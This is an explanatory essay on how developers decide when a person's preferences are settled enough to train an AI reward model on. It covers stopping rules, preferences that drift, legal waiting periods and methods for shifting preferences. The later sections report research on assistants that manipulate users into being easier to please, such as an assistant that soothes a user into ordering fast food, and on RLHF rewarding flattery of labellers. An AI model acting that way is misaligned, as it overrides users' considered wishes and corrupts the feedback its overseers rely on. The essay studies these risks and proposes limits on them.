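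Suppose Ruth judges drafts only on candour and brevity, each scored out of 10. She puts a weight of w on candour and 1 - w on brevity. Draft A scores 8 for candour and 3 for brevity, so it is worth 3 + 5w to her. Draft B scores 5 and 7, so it is worth 7 - 2w. A is the better draft if w is above 0.57.

Her answers so far show that w lies between 0.5 and 0.7. If the developer picks A, she loses at most 0.5, which happens if w is 0.5. If it picks B, she loses at most 0.9, which happens if w is 0.7, so A is the safer choice. One more answer shows that w is at least 0.55, which cuts the worst-case regret of A to 0.15. With a tolerance of 0.2, the developer can stop asking, even though w could still be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.7.

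Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, extend the method to systems that act over many steps. If the minimax regret is 0.15, no other way of acting would beat the chosen one by more than 0.15, whichever of the remaining possible preferences is true. The developer doesn't need to estimate how likely each preference is, and can skip questions about parts of the reward that wouldn't change what the system does.

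A stopping rule can save a lot of questions. Braziunas and Boutilier (2012), in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, simulated customers choosing a rental car from about 61 billion possible configurations. Fully describing one customer's preferences took 378 numbers. All but one of their methods for choosing questions reduced regret from 0.30 to 0.05 in fewer than 40 questions.

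Each answer permanently rules out every preference that contradicts it, so if Ruth misclicks once, the developer may rule out her real preference. The guarantee then covers only preferences she doesn't hold. Braziunas and Boutilier left tests with people for later work, and people's answers may depend on the wording and order of the questions.

### Settled for one decision but not for another

Now suppose the developer uses what it learned about Ruth to choose between two other drafts. Her preference isn't settled enough for this decision, even though it was for the first. Draft C scores 10 for candour and 0 for brevity, and draft D scores 4 for candour and 10 for brevity, so C is better if w is above 0.625. Since w could be anything from 0.55 to 0.7, the regret from either choice could be as much as 1.2, eight times what the developer accepted for A.

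Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues faced this problem in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026). They asked 26 people how the American system for allocating donor hearts should trade off six outcomes, including years of life gained, survival on the waiting list and the distance each heart travels. The allocation rules that hospitals could adopt will change with the patients, the supply of hearts and medical practice. The researchers point out that a regret bound calculated for one set of options generally doesn't carry over to another.

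They therefore kept asking until their method had estimated each person's six weights to within 0.05, which limits the error for any set of options. This took about 40 questions per person on average, with a range of 17 to 74. The standard is demanding, since meeting it by limiting regret would have meant reducing the worst-case regret over all conceivable outcomes to 0.00125, half the square of 0.05.

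A reward model should meet the same standard, because it scores replies to prompts nobody has written yet. A developer who can't meet it should recalculate the regret whenever the assistant starts handling a new kind of message.

Even the stricter guarantee holds only if people answer exactly and a weighted sum describes what they want. Zilberstein and colleagues tested these assumptions by asking each person ten more questions. Not counting answers of "too close to call", the learned weights predicted 80% of the choices, and about 6% of the choices contradicted the weights by more than 0.1. If both assumptions held, no choice could contradict the weights by more than about 0.07, so some people must have made mistakes or had preferences that a weighted sum doesn't describe. The ten questions came right after the others, so they can't show whether the weights would hold a week later.

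### Stopping when the expected loss is below the cost of asking

The worst case may be very unlikely, so a developer who guards against it can ask far too many questions. The developer can instead weight each possible preference by its probability. Bourdache, Perny and Spanjaard (2020), in *Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization*, start with a probability distribution over the person's weights and update it after each answer, allowing for mistakes. They then average the loss from recommending one option instead of another, counting the loss as zero wherever the recommended option is at least as good. They stop asking when this average falls below a threshold.

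Suppose option X is to state the survival odds at the start of a message, and option Y is to wait until the owner asks. The developer measures the value of X over Y in minutes, as the time Ruth would give up per message to have X. Its estimate is a normal distribution with mean m = 2 and standard deviation s = 4, so there is a 31% chance that she is better off with Y. If the developer chooses X now:

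expected loss = s × φ(m/s) - m × Φ(-m/s)

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve at a point, and Φ is the share of the area under the curve to the left of that point. The result is 4 × 0.352 - 2 × 0.309, or about 0.79 minutes per message.

Perfect knowledge of Ruth's preference would save an average of 0.79 minutes per message, so questioning her can't save more than that on average. If the assistant will send 500 of these messages, the limit is about 6.6 hours, and a 20-minute session is easily worth trying. Suppose the session leaves the mean at 2 but cuts the deviation to 1. The expected loss falls to about 0.01 minutes per message, or about four minutes over all 500. Another 20-minute session would take more time than it could be expected to save, so the developer should stop.

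The developer can rely on this rule to decide when to stop asking Ruth questions, but not when to continue. If the expected loss is less than the burden of asking, more questions would waste her time. They may still waste it if the loss is greater, because her answers might not give the developer enough information to change its choice.

Bourdache and colleagues suggest setting the threshold at a percentage of the initial regret. A threshold in minutes is better here, because 5% of the initial loss may be a lot for the prognosis but is very little for the sign-off. Their measure also compares the recommended option with one rival at a time. With two options this gives the full expected loss, but with many it underestimates the loss, because different rivals may be best under different preferences.

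### Stopping when no question is informative enough

In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) developed a rule for robots that learn what their users want, such as how far to stay from obstacles when clearing a table. They measure, in bits, how much information a question would provide. This is the robot's uncertainty about the answer, minus the part that comes from the person being unsure how to answer.

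Suppose the developer thinks Ruth is equally likely to prefer either of two drafts. Her answer gives the developer about 0.53 bits of information if she would pick her preferred draft 90% of the time, but only about 0.03 bits if she would pick it 60% of the time.

Each question also has a penalty, measured on the same scale. Bıyık and colleagues proved that the robot should stop if and only if every available question has a penalty larger than the information it would bring. The proof relies on the overlap between answers. On average, a question reveals no more after other questions than it would now, so if no single question is worth asking now, a series of questions isn't either.

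This guarantee covers information, not decisions, so one bit of information about Ruth's sign-off counts as much as one bit about how she gives a prognosis. The rule can also end the questioning when the developer has learned almost nothing, because each question is worth about 0.03 bits if Ruth wavers on everything.

It also isn't obvious how to weigh bits of information against a person's time. Bıyık and colleagues set their exchange rate by simulating 100 users and finding where learning levelled off. With 100 other simulated users, the rule stopped the questions close to the best moment by their own measure. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) reports the same result, again with simulated users. The 2019 study with real people didn't test the rule, because everyone answered a fixed 30 questions.

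### Stopping when a material loss is unlikely

Calvo Pascual and Mazurek (2026), in *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support*, set explicit thresholds for when to stop. Their program looks for the best of several options by asking how many times better one is than another. After each answer it ranks the options again, then usually asks about the top-ranked option and the highest-ranked option not yet compared with it. It stops when there is at most a 10% chance that the top-ranked option is more than 5% worse than the best option. It also stops if it reaches its limit of two questions per option beyond an initial set.

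They tested the rule on 1,000 simulated people in each of six settings.

| Options | Noise in the answers | Runs that met the 10% limit | Share of those runs with a loss above 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Low | 68% | 0.4% |
| 11 | Medium | 51% | 1.8% |
| 11 | High | 36% | 7.6% |
| 15 | Low | 70% | 0.1% |
| 15 | Medium | 49% | 3.5% |
| 15 | High | 28% | 9.5% |

All the failure rates are below 10%, though the true rates could be slightly above that when noise is high. The other runs reached the cap without meeting the limit. Reaching the cap doesn't mean a preference is settled, so Calvo Pascual and Mazurek have the program report why it stopped, which is a good habit for any developer.

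These results depend on a cautious assumption about how noisy people's answers are. When the program began by assuming less noise, about 17% of its stops in the noisiest settings led to a loss above 5%. The program also asks about each pair only once, so it can't directly detect whether someone would answer differently tomorrow. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek say the main next step is a test with people.

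### When the preference moves overnight

All these rules treat a person's answers as readings of a fixed quantity. In the example with the survival odds, the developer put the value of X over Y at 2 minutes after one session, with a standard deviation of 1. If the value itself also shifts between sessions, by an amount that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 2, the standard deviation for Ruth's preference next week is √(1² + 2²), or about 2.24, up from 1.

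| What the developer knows | Deviation | Expected loss per message | Over 500 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before asking | 4 | 0.79 minutes | 6.6 hours |
| After one session, if the preference is fixed | 1 | 0.01 minutes | 4 minutes |
| After one session, measured against the later preference | 2.24 | 0.23 minutes | 1.9 hours |
| After unlimited questions on the same day | 2 | 0.17 minutes | 1.4 hours |

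The developer thinks that four minutes are at stake when the real figure is nearly two hours. It could learn more about how Ruth feels that day by asking more questions on the same day, but this can't bring the loss below about 0.17 minutes per message. A developer who follows any of these rules exactly can therefore stop asking when it is very confident in a preference that is only a passing mood.

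Bıyık's proof fails for the same reason. A question that would reveal nothing new this evening may be informative next week if Ruth's preference has changed. In *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, Bıyık (2022) accepts that a fixed reward is often too simple. His example is a driver stuck behind a slow car, who starts to care more about speed and less about avoiding a collision. He models such changes as switches between moods, each with its own reward, and asks series of linked questions to learn what causes the switches.

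Asking on several days helps if Ruth's moods vary around a lasting preference. If each day's mood has a deviation of about 1.41, the difference between her preferences on two days has a deviation of 2. Answers from a single day, however many, then leave an expected loss of about 0.05 minutes measured against the lasting preference. Averaging over four days halves the deviation due to mood and brings the loss below 0.001 minutes, provided that the estimate stays near 2 and the developer asks enough questions each day to cancel out slips.

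If each shift is instead a real change of mind, averaging mixes her current view with views she has given up. The developer should then rely on her latest answers and expect them to go out of date.

Either way, the expected-loss rule is still useful. The developer has to estimate from repeated sessions how much the preference changes, and include that change when calculating the loss.

### How constant checking produces false stops

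Suppose the developer checks after every answer and stops after four matching answers in a row. A vet who answers by tossing a coin has a one in eight chance of giving four matching answers if asked only four times, but a 46% chance of giving four in a row within ten answers and a 77% chance within twenty. If she does, the developer will record a firm preference that she doesn't have.

Statistical tests have the same problem. Peter Armitage, C. K. McPherson and B. C. Rowe (1969) calculated how often a researcher would find a difference that doesn't exist by testing repeatedly as data come in and stopping at the first result significant at the 5% level. The chance is 5% with one test, about 14% with five and about 25% with twenty.

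Rules based on updated probabilities, such as Calvo Pascual and Mazurek's, are more reliable. If their assumptions are right, a 10% risk means the same thing however often the program checks it. But false stops became much more common when Calvo Pascual and Mazurek assumed too little noise. Moods cause a similar error if the program treats one evening's answers as independent.

The developer can reduce false stops by checking only at the end of each session and fixing the number of sessions in advance. To keep the total risk at or below 5% over five checks, it can allow 1% at each. It can also require the person to confirm the preference with fresh answers on another day. A coin-tosser who reached four in a row has a one in sixteen chance of giving that same answer four more times, so this would cut the 77% to about 5%.

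### A combined rule

The rule below is a synthesis of the methods described so far. Nobody has tested it as a whole. Before the first question, the developer writes down which decisions the answers will govern, how large a loss it can accept, when it will check and when it will give up. It then stops only if all four of these conditions hold at a scheduled check:

1. The expected loss, including shifts between sessions, is less than the cost of another session.
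2. When the person answers the same questions in sessions at least a week apart, changes that would alter what the AI does are rare.
3. A second wording produces such changes no more often than an unchanged repeat does.
4. The person revises conflicting answers no more often than control pairs.

The conditions detect different failures. Ruth's choice of the blunt draft passes the second condition but fails the fourth, and the conflict between her comparisons and her scores appears only when the question changes. The developer should calculate the expected loss first, because the other tests are unnecessary if that loss is trivial, as it is for her sign-off.

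Small samples can make the last two conditions too easy to meet. If Ruth reviews ten conflicts and revises none, her true rate of revision could still be as high as 26%. The developer therefore needs to set a minimum number of trials as well as a limit on changes.

The four conditions together can also be too strict. If each condition wrongly rejects a settled preference 10% of the time, and the errors are independent, about a third of settled preferences will fail at least one, so the rule needs a cap. A developer who reaches the cap should record which condition failed and leave the preference marked as unsettled.

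### Tighter thresholds when training is hard to undo

The loss a developer can accept depends on how long it will use the same training target. Suppose another session would take 30 minutes of Ruth's time. If the developer retrains the assistant after every 50 messages, it can accept an expected loss of up to 0.6 minutes per message. If it will use the same target for 2,500 messages, the limit is 0.012 minutes. The loss of 0.23 minutes in the example is within the first limit but nearly twenty times the second.

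A longer commitment also gives Ruth's preference more time to change. If her changes of mind build up at random, their deviation doubles each time the period quadruples. A deviation of 2 then grows to 4, and the expected loss is back at 0.79 minutes even if the developer knows exactly what she wants today. Asking her more now won't reduce that loss, so the developer has to plan to ask again later.

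These thresholds are illustrations of how the combined rule might tighten.

| | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per message | Below 0.6 minutes | Below 0.012 minutes |
| Sessions | Two, a week apart | Four or more, over several months |
| Repeats without a change that matters | 15 (the true rate could be 18%) | 60 (the true rate could be 5%) |
| Worst-case regret | Optional | Below a fixed limit |

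Worst-case regret belongs in the stricter column because an average can hide a rare disaster. If an owner has a dog put down after misreading a message, hundreds of slightly better messages to other owners don't make up for it.

Making the training easier to undo will often take less work than meeting the stricter thresholds. The developer can keep the previous version of the assistant, store the original answers and try the new version on a few messages first.

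### Waiting periods in law

Legislators have to write stopping rules for irreversible decisions. Oregon's assisted dying law, in force since 1997, required a terminally ill patient to make two spoken requests at least 15 days apart and a written one in front of witnesses. Two doctors had to confirm that the patient qualified, and the patient had to hear about alternatives such as hospice care.

Some countries require a longer wait for assisted dying when the person would otherwise live longer. Belgium requires a month between the written request and the death if the patient isn't expected to die soon. In 2021, Canada dropped its ten-day wait for people whose natural death was reasonably foreseeable, but set a minimum of 90 days for assessing everyone else.

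Waiting also has a downside. California cut its 15-day wait to 48 hours in 2022, after many patients had died before they could complete the process. Since 2020, Oregon has waived its wait for patients who are likely to die before it ends.

Few people withdraw a formal request for an assisted death. Health Canada reported that people withdrew about 2% of the written requests made in 2022, while about 13% ended because the person died of another cause first. In Oregon, about a third of the people who have received a prescription never took the drugs. Many of them died of their illness first, and some wanted the drugs mainly for reassurance, so that figure doesn't show how many changed their minds.

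People change their minds much more often at an earlier stage. Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues (2000) interviewed terminally ill Americans twice, a few months apart. Half of those who had seriously considered euthanasia or assisted suicide for themselves were no longer considering it at the second interview, and almost as many others had started to consider it. People who make a formal request have probably thought about it for longer, so the Canadian figure is weak evidence of what someone would want after a first conversation.

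Feelings can also swing within days. Harvey Chochinov and colleagues (1999) asked 168 cancer patients in palliative care to rate their will to live twice a day on a 100-point scale. The typical change between two ratings was under 10 points, even four weeks apart, but each patient's largest change within a week averaged about 49 points. Most pairs of ratings would have made these patients look stable, yet a doctor who relied on a single request could have heard it when the patient's will to live was unusually low.

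Withdrawal rates can't show whether a waiting period prevents mistakes, because nobody knows what the same people would have done without it. Better evidence comes from handgun sales. Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin (2017) compared American states as they introduced or dropped waiting periods, and found that a delay of a few days reduced gun homicides by about 17%, with a smaller fall in gun suicides. The inconvenience may have put off some buyers, but the result suggests that some dangerous moods pass during a short delay.

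Cooling-off periods let people change their minds after agreeing to a contract. European Union law gives consumers 14 days to cancel most purchases made online or at the door, and an American federal rule gives them three business days for many door-to-door sales. Jeff Sovern (2014) surveyed American sellers and found that few customers used the right to cancel. But the German fashion retailer Zalando has said its customers return about half of what they order, largely because they can't try clothes on until the order arrives. A delay can therefore change many more decisions when it brings new information.

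The two kinds of law also treat silence differently. A patient in Oregon who does nothing after the first request doesn't get the drugs, but a customer who does nothing during a cooling-off period is bound by the purchase. A developer can use both defaults. If Ruth never replies to a follow-up question about how to give a prognosis, the developer should treat the matter as open, but it can take her silence about the sign-off as agreement.

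## What to do when the answers keep changing

Some preferences will fail the combined stopping rule however many sessions the developer runs, and the assistant still has to write something. Suppose the developer asks Ruth in six weekly sessions whether a message should state the survival odds at the start (A) or leave them out until the owner asks (B). She has probably changed her mind if her answers are AAABBB, but is probably still undecided if they are ABABAB. The developer can't distinguish these cases by counting answers, because both contain three As and three Bs.

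### Finding out why the answers changed

| Cause | Test | What to do with the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Answers scatter without direction over several occasions | Average them, or use a training method that tolerates wrong labels |
| Changed mind | Answers move one way and stay there on later occasions | Rely on the answers given since the change |
| Incomplete preference | A small improvement to one option fails to break an apparent tie | Don't infer a ranking; ask about the particular case |
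| Influence | Answers follow what the person has recently seen | Find out whether the person accepts the influence |

Keswani and colleagues pair the first two causes with the same remedies: more weight on recent answers when preferences have really changed, and noise-tolerant training when answers scatter.

Six answers to the same question are too few to tell random variation from a change of mind. Three As and three Bs can come in 20 orders, and two of those (AAABBB and BBBAAA) contain a single clean switch. Someone who answered at random and happened to give three of each would therefore have a 10% chance of appearing to have changed her mind. With five of each answer, the chance falls below 1%. Perfect alternation is equally rare among random answers, so a long run of it should make the developer check the procedure. For example, the person may be answering at lunchtime one week and late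 in the evening the next.

The better test is to keep asking for a while after the apparent switch. In the trolley-style dilemmas, people who had switched sides once were much more likely than others to switch again, so a single switch is weak evidence of a lasting change.

When a person's answers change, the record may not show whether they reconsidered or the assistant influenced them. If Ruth has spent two months reading an assistant's gentle drafts, her move from A to B may come from the drafts. The developer can test for this by randomly choosing which drafts people see. Suppose 100 vets use an assistant that leaves out the odds and 100 use one that states them. A month later, 65% of the first group prefer to leave the odds for later, compared with 45% of the second. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large, so the drafts have changed some of the vets' preferences. But the vets may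 have learned something true from the drafts, such as how calmly owners reply to a gentle message, so the developer still has to ask them whether they are content with the change.

### The small-improvement test

A person's preference between two options is incomplete when she neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. This is easy to mistake for indifference, because in both cases she says she can't choose.

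Suppose Ruth can't choose between a blunt draft and a gentle one. If she is indifferent, she values the two exactly equally, so any improvement to one should make her prefer it. The developer fixes a clumsy sentence in the gentle draft and confirms that she prefers the corrected version to the original. It then asks her to choose between the corrected draft and the blunt one. If she still can't, she wasn't indifferent between the original two.

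A person may have no preference between a blunt draft that gives survival odds and a gentle one that leaves them out, and still have none after a sentence in the gentle draft is corrected. Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), called this pattern the mark of incommensurability. Philosophers disagree about what explains it. Ruth Chang argues that the two options can be "on a par", meaning that they are comparable but neither is better and they aren't equal. John Broome thinks it is vague which one is better. The developer doesn't have to settle this disagreement, because a reward model misdescribes the person on either view. If it gives the two original drafts the same score, it must score the corrected gentle draft above the blunt one. The assistant will then start withholding survival odds because of a small correction to the wording.

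An improvement may also fail because Ruth's answers are noisy and the improvement was small. Repeating the choices can help test this explanation. Suppose she picks the corrected gentle draft over the original 80% of the time, and splits evenly between the original and the blunt draft. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, she should then pick the corrected draft over the blunt one 80% of the time too. If she picks it only 11 times in 20, that is strong evidence against the formula, since a person with fixed utilities would pick it 11 times or fewer only about 1% of the time. Twenty repeats of one question are a lot to ask, and she will remember the drafts, so the developer needs several pairs that pose the same conflict.

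### What stated reasons add

Choices alone often don't show why a person's answers change. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 Americans about who should receive a kidney and had them explain their choices as they made them. Two of the three comparisons were close calls on which people in earlier research had often contradicted themselves.

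Four of the 20 participants changed an opinion while explaining it. One had said that the hours a patient could work after the transplant shouldn't matter, but while comparing two patients began to treat working hours as a sign of the patient's quality of life, and gave them weight. A developer who saw only the clicks would see working hours count in one answer and not in another, and might well dismiss the change as noise. Two others changed their minds about whether dependants were relevant when the interviewer asked for their reasons.

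Other explanations suggested that the question was defective. Six participants were unsure of their judgments, and some wanted more information about the patients. The researchers note that people who have to guess at missing details may guess differently at different times. Two participants thought that dependants mattered only if they, or the patient, were young. The comparisons gave the number of dependants but not their ages, so someone with that view could picture toddlers one day and teenagers another, and choose differently even though her values hadn't changed. The developer has to include the ages in the question, because neither averaging nor reweighting would fix this problem.

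People's reasons can also reveal a consistent rule behind choices that seem erratic. The interviewers told participants that people on dialysis live for five to ten years on average, and several then considered time on the waiting list only if it reached that range. Their choices would look inconsistent under a model that gives every extra year equal weight.

One participant tried to give each patient points and got stuck when the totals seemed equal. The participant may have been indifferent, lacked information or had an incomplete preference. Nobody checked whether giving one of the patients an extra year of life would break the tie.

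The interviews covered only 20 people, with no second session to see whether the changes lasted. They also had no comparison group that chose in silence, so talking may have caused some of the changes it revealed. Participants sometimes confused how they had decided with the policy they would recommend to a hospital. Choice blindness experiments also showed that people can give fluent reasons for choices they never made, so a stated reason is best used as a prediction to test. If working hours really matter to someone as a sign of quality of life, they should affect that person's choices between new patients a week later.

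### Two records, several targets

The developer now has to turn Ruth's record into something to train on. The obvious candidates treat AAABBB and ABABAB as follows.

| Training target | AAABBB | ABABAB |
|---|---|---|
| Latest answer | B | B |
| Plain average | 50% B | 50% B |
| Each earlier answer has half the weight of the next | 89% B | 67% B |
| Each earlier answer has 95% of the weight of the next | 54% B | 51% B |

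Averaging all the answers is right for the vet who wavers, while using only the latest answer is right for the vet who has changed her mind. Each method is wrong for the other vet because it treats both records the same way.

Giving each answer half the weight of the next one picks up a change of mind, but it also shows a two-to-one preference when someone only alternates. From oldest to newest, the six answers get weights of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, which add up to 63. In AAABBB, the Bs have 56 of the 63, or 89%. In ABABAB, they have 42, or 67%. If the developer had stopped a week earlier, the alternating answers would have been ABABA and shown a 68% preference for A.

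Training can amplify this error. In the Bradley-Terry formula, 67% corresponds to a utility gap of 0.69, and an optimiser that searches for high scores will push the assistant towards B in message after message. Halving the weights also discards most of the evidence, so however many answers Ruth gives, the estimate varies about as much as a plain average of three. A 5% discount creates almost no false preference for the vet who alternates, but three Bs in a row barely move the estimate for the vet who has changed her mind. No single discount suits both, so the developer still has to work out which vet is alternating and which has changed her mind.

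A developer could instead keep the whole distribution of answers, recording that Ruth chose each option half the time, which is more honest than recording a single winner. But this doesn't settle which draft to send, and an assistant that sampled from the distribution would give the odds to about half of owners at random. The split is better used as a reason to look for a draft that fits both answers, such as one saying that the clinic can go through the survival figures whenever the owner wants them. The developer should also keep the date of every answer, or a person who has changed her mind will look permanently undecided.

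Finally, the developer can leave the training target open and have the assistant ask Ruth before it sends each message. This works best when her preference is incomplete, because she may be able to decide about a particular owner and dog even when she can't rank the options in general. At 20 seconds each, 500 messages would take her nearly three hours. Her answers would also reflect her mood at the time, so asking each time is a poor remedy for noise.

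*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proposes a middle option, in which a model infers the person's current reward from a few recent examples whenever that reward is needed, without retraining. The method also uses response times as a sign of how strong a preference is. That fits the kidney data, where people took longer over the answers they were less likely to repeat, although the link was weak.

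### Methods for preferences that drift

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, built the discount into direct preference optimization, which trains the system directly on stored comparisons. They multiply the penalty for each comparison by

γ^(T - t - 1)

where T is the present, t is when the person answered, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. A γ of 0.5 halves the weight at every step. In several of their experiments they used 0.95, at which an answer loses half its weight in about 14 steps.

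They simulated a sudden change in preferences by spreading 10,000 comparisons over 100 time steps and having one automatic reward model label the early ones and another label the rest. They then tested whether the trained system had learned the later preferences. When the change was recent and affected most of the comparisons, their method beat the ordinary one by up to 20 percentage points. The ordinary method had learned the old preferences because most of the data reflected them. With gradual change the advantage was around 10 points, and with no change the two methods performed equally well.

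That last result is reassuring, but it doesn't cover a person like the second Ruth, because Son and colleagues didn't test people who waver. An automatic labeller with fixed preferences gives steady answers, so discounting old ones does little harm.

Their theory recommends a discount of γ = 1 - √(B/(dT)), where d is the number of features the model uses and B is a limit on how far the preferences move in total. If B is four times as large, the recommended rate of forgetting doubles. The formula requires the developer to know B, which is what they are trying to find out. Drift also increases the data needed to halve the guaranteed limit on error. That limit shrinks with the fourth root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes 16 times as many, compared with four times as many under standard results for preferences that don't change.

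Discounting everything by age has another drawback, because people rarely change their minds about everything at once. Someone who used to want short answers and now wants detailed ones still wants them to be accurate. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *PEARL*, call this partial stationarity and propose forgetting only where predictions have gone wrong. Their system chooses between replies from several AI models and keeps a running average of its prediction errors for each user:

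new average = 0.3 × old average + 0.7 × latest error

When its prediction error for a user is larger than that user's running average, the system increases its uncertainty estimates for the features involved in that prediction and leaves its other estimates unchanged. It also experiments more with users whom it predicts badly. The system was tested on the PRISM ratings with simulated changes of preference. At a moderate level of change, it scored 4 points higher than a simple system that always picks the reply it expects to score highest, and 3 to 10 points higher than methods that forget everything at the same rate. When preferences were stable, it did about as well as the simple system.

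The alarm responds quickly because it is sensitive. If Ruth's running error is 0.10 and one prediction misses by 0.50, the average jumps to 0.38. A stray click would cause that jump as easily as a change of mind, and the system restored some uncertainty after about 40% of interactions. One accurate prediction brings the average back down to about 0.18, so slips do little lasting harm. A user who keeps alternating is harder to handle because her errors would stay high and the system would go on experimenting on her. The preference changes in this test were also simulated.

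According to *ARF-RLHF* (2025), a fixed scorer is stable but may fail once preferences shift, while an adaptive one may become unstable, so faster learning isn't always better. All systems that learn from feedback also lag behind changes in preferences, because feedback arrives only after the person has seen a result. *PREFER* (2026), a system that summarises product reviews for individual users, lagged behind a simulated user whose interests moved gradually from one topic to another. A version that chose its evidence partly at random recovered better because it kept showing the user things that the old preference would have filtered out.

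*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* uses a rule in which the AI's estimate of the user's values moves a fraction λ of the way towards their current values at each step. If those values change steadily, the estimate settles 1/λ steps behind. With λ at 0.1, the assistant acts on the values the user held ten steps earlier.

An assistant that reads a user's past conversations can see the latest evidence for itself, but it may still get the preference wrong. According to *BeliefShift* (2026), most tests of such assistants check whether they remember what a user said and assume that it stays true. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on six-month histories of simulated users whose lives change. In one history, a user who enjoys Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and starts to want direct advice, but never says so. When the models got a question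 about a changed preference wrong, all 25 picked the outdated preference more often than they would have if their errors had been spread evenly across the wrong options. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of all the questions correctly, although the researchers had kept only questions that five models got wrong without the history, and newer models may do better.

For two of the newest models in the test, trimming the history to the relevant conversations didn't help, but adding a single sentence stating the change raised accuracy by 11 to 22 points. The history already contained the facts, but the models failed to infer the change from them. So if Ruth changes her mind, the developer should write that down in plain words. It should probably also avoid showing the assistant her old preference. *When Context Changes* (2026) reports that GPT-4o never returned an outdated preference,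 but a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, did so 14.8% of the time when a reminder of the old preference, clearly marked as history, was far from the question, and 36.7% of the time when it was close.

### When the assistant can change the preference

So far the assistant has only tried to keep up with Ruth's changing preferences. But an assistant that talks to her every day can also change what she wants, as the system in the conspiracy example changed Bob.

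Carroll and colleagues model this as a dynamic reward Markov decision process. In a standard Markov decision process, an AI takes an action, the situation changes, and one fixed reward function scores the result. In theirs, the reward function depends on the person's state of mind, which includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences, and the AI's actions can change that state. The AI can therefore also earn reward by making the person easier to please.

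In one example, Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to forget that and order her some fast food. If the assistant learned in training to maximise her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries satisfies her more than encouraging better habits. Alice ends up content and would say that the assistant had served her well, but she would have been horrified by this outcome when she made her original request.

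For a simple class of cases, there is a proof that if changing a person's preferences leads to a higher average reward than leaving them alone, a system that maximises moment-by-moment reward will change them once it plans far enough ahead. Planning less far ahead doesn't reliably help. A system that looks only one step ahead will choose clickbait, which people click on now and resent later, while one that looked further ahead would avoid it.

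Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to choose which moment's preferences count and find a failure in each, so choosing the moment more carefully may not fix the developer's problem.

| Whose evaluation counts | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Rewards the AI for making the person easier to please |
| The person's at the end | Permits any influence that the person ends up approving of |
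| The person's at the start | Locks in early preferences, even if the person is later miserable |
| Those the person would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping the person improve on that path, and can still lead to unwanted influence |
| The person's at each moment, with no influence allowed | May leave almost nothing the AI can do |
| The person's now, looking one step ahead | Misses long-term harm and makes the AI less capable |
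| A privileged set, such as idealized preferences | Someone has to choose the set, and pursuing it can still push the person away from it |
| Every set the person could come to have | May permit only inaction |

Ordinary RLHF has been compared to counting a person's evaluation at the end, because labellers judge a reply after reading it. This gives the system an incentive to flatter the labellers.

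The last row is the paper's own cautious proposal. A way of behaving is acceptable only if the person would rate it at least as highly as the AI doing nothing, in every state of mind they could reach. Among the acceptable ways, the developer picks one whose rating can't be raised in one state of mind without lowering it in another. These invented ratings show how the proposal works for Ruth.

| What the assistant does | Ruth now | Ruth after a year of gentle drafts |
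|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Always writes a blunt draft | +3 | -1 |
| Always writes a gentle draft | -2 | +4 |
| Writes both and lets her choose | +1 | +1 |

Each possible Ruth vetoes one of the single drafts, so the assistant should write both. If writing both weren't an option, the assistant could do nothing. And if Ruth could come to resent all AI drafts, that possible Ruth would veto everything. The criterion is too strict to run an assistant by, but it is a good way to find actions that none of her possible selves could object to. The example also suggests that a developer who gets stuck should look for more options before choosing which possible self to follow.

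The mathematics doesn't determine which influence is bad. The same numbers that describe Bob's case could describe a man who dreads exercise until his assistant coaxes him into it, and most people would judge the two cases differently. Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no definitive answer, but they are cautiously optimistic because people already help one another acceptably without a theory that accounts for how they change.

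### Limits on influence

*Constructive Alignment* starts from the same model and objects that the cautious criterion makes the problem trivial, since doing nothing always passes. Its proposal is to accept that an AI will influence people and to limit how. It treats a person's preferences as layers, running from momentary wants through practical goals and commitments to abstract values, and it sets five constraints on the AI:

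1. It shouldn't create lasting conflict between the layers.
2. The person should endorse the course of events when looking back on it.
3. It may shift the person's preferences only so far in total, and only so fast.
4. It shouldn't increase factual errors in the beliefs behind the preferences.
5. When it is unsure what the person wants, it should keep the person's options open.

This would let the assistant show Ruth how owners respond to gentle drafts, but not nudge her towards them every day until she stopped asking for anything else. That is closer to how a good colleague behaves than any of the eight objectives is.

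The constraints can't be applied until someone decides how to measure a shift in preferences, how large a shift is acceptable, and what to compare it with. The paper leaves all three open. It suggests that the baseline might be minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in others. Ruth's preferences could move a long way under a good human mentor, so the choice of baseline may determine whether the assistant has broken the limit. The paper also concedes that a baseline without intervention suits cases of manipulation but fails where a person's existing path is harmful, as in addiction, so someone still has to judge which changes are improvements.

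Two of the constraints are weaker than they look. Endorsement in hindsight has the same flaw as counting the evaluation at the end, because a sufficiently persuasive assistant can secure it. The limit on influence compares the average preference under the AI with the average under the baseline. An assistant equally likely to push Ruth to either extreme would leave that average unchanged and satisfy the limit. A developer should also limit how far each person's preferences move. The proposal includes no experiment, so nobody knows whether these limits would restrain a real system.

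### Which self decides

Philosophers have debated this problem outside the context of AI, asking which of a person's selves has the authority to say what should happen when her preferences change.

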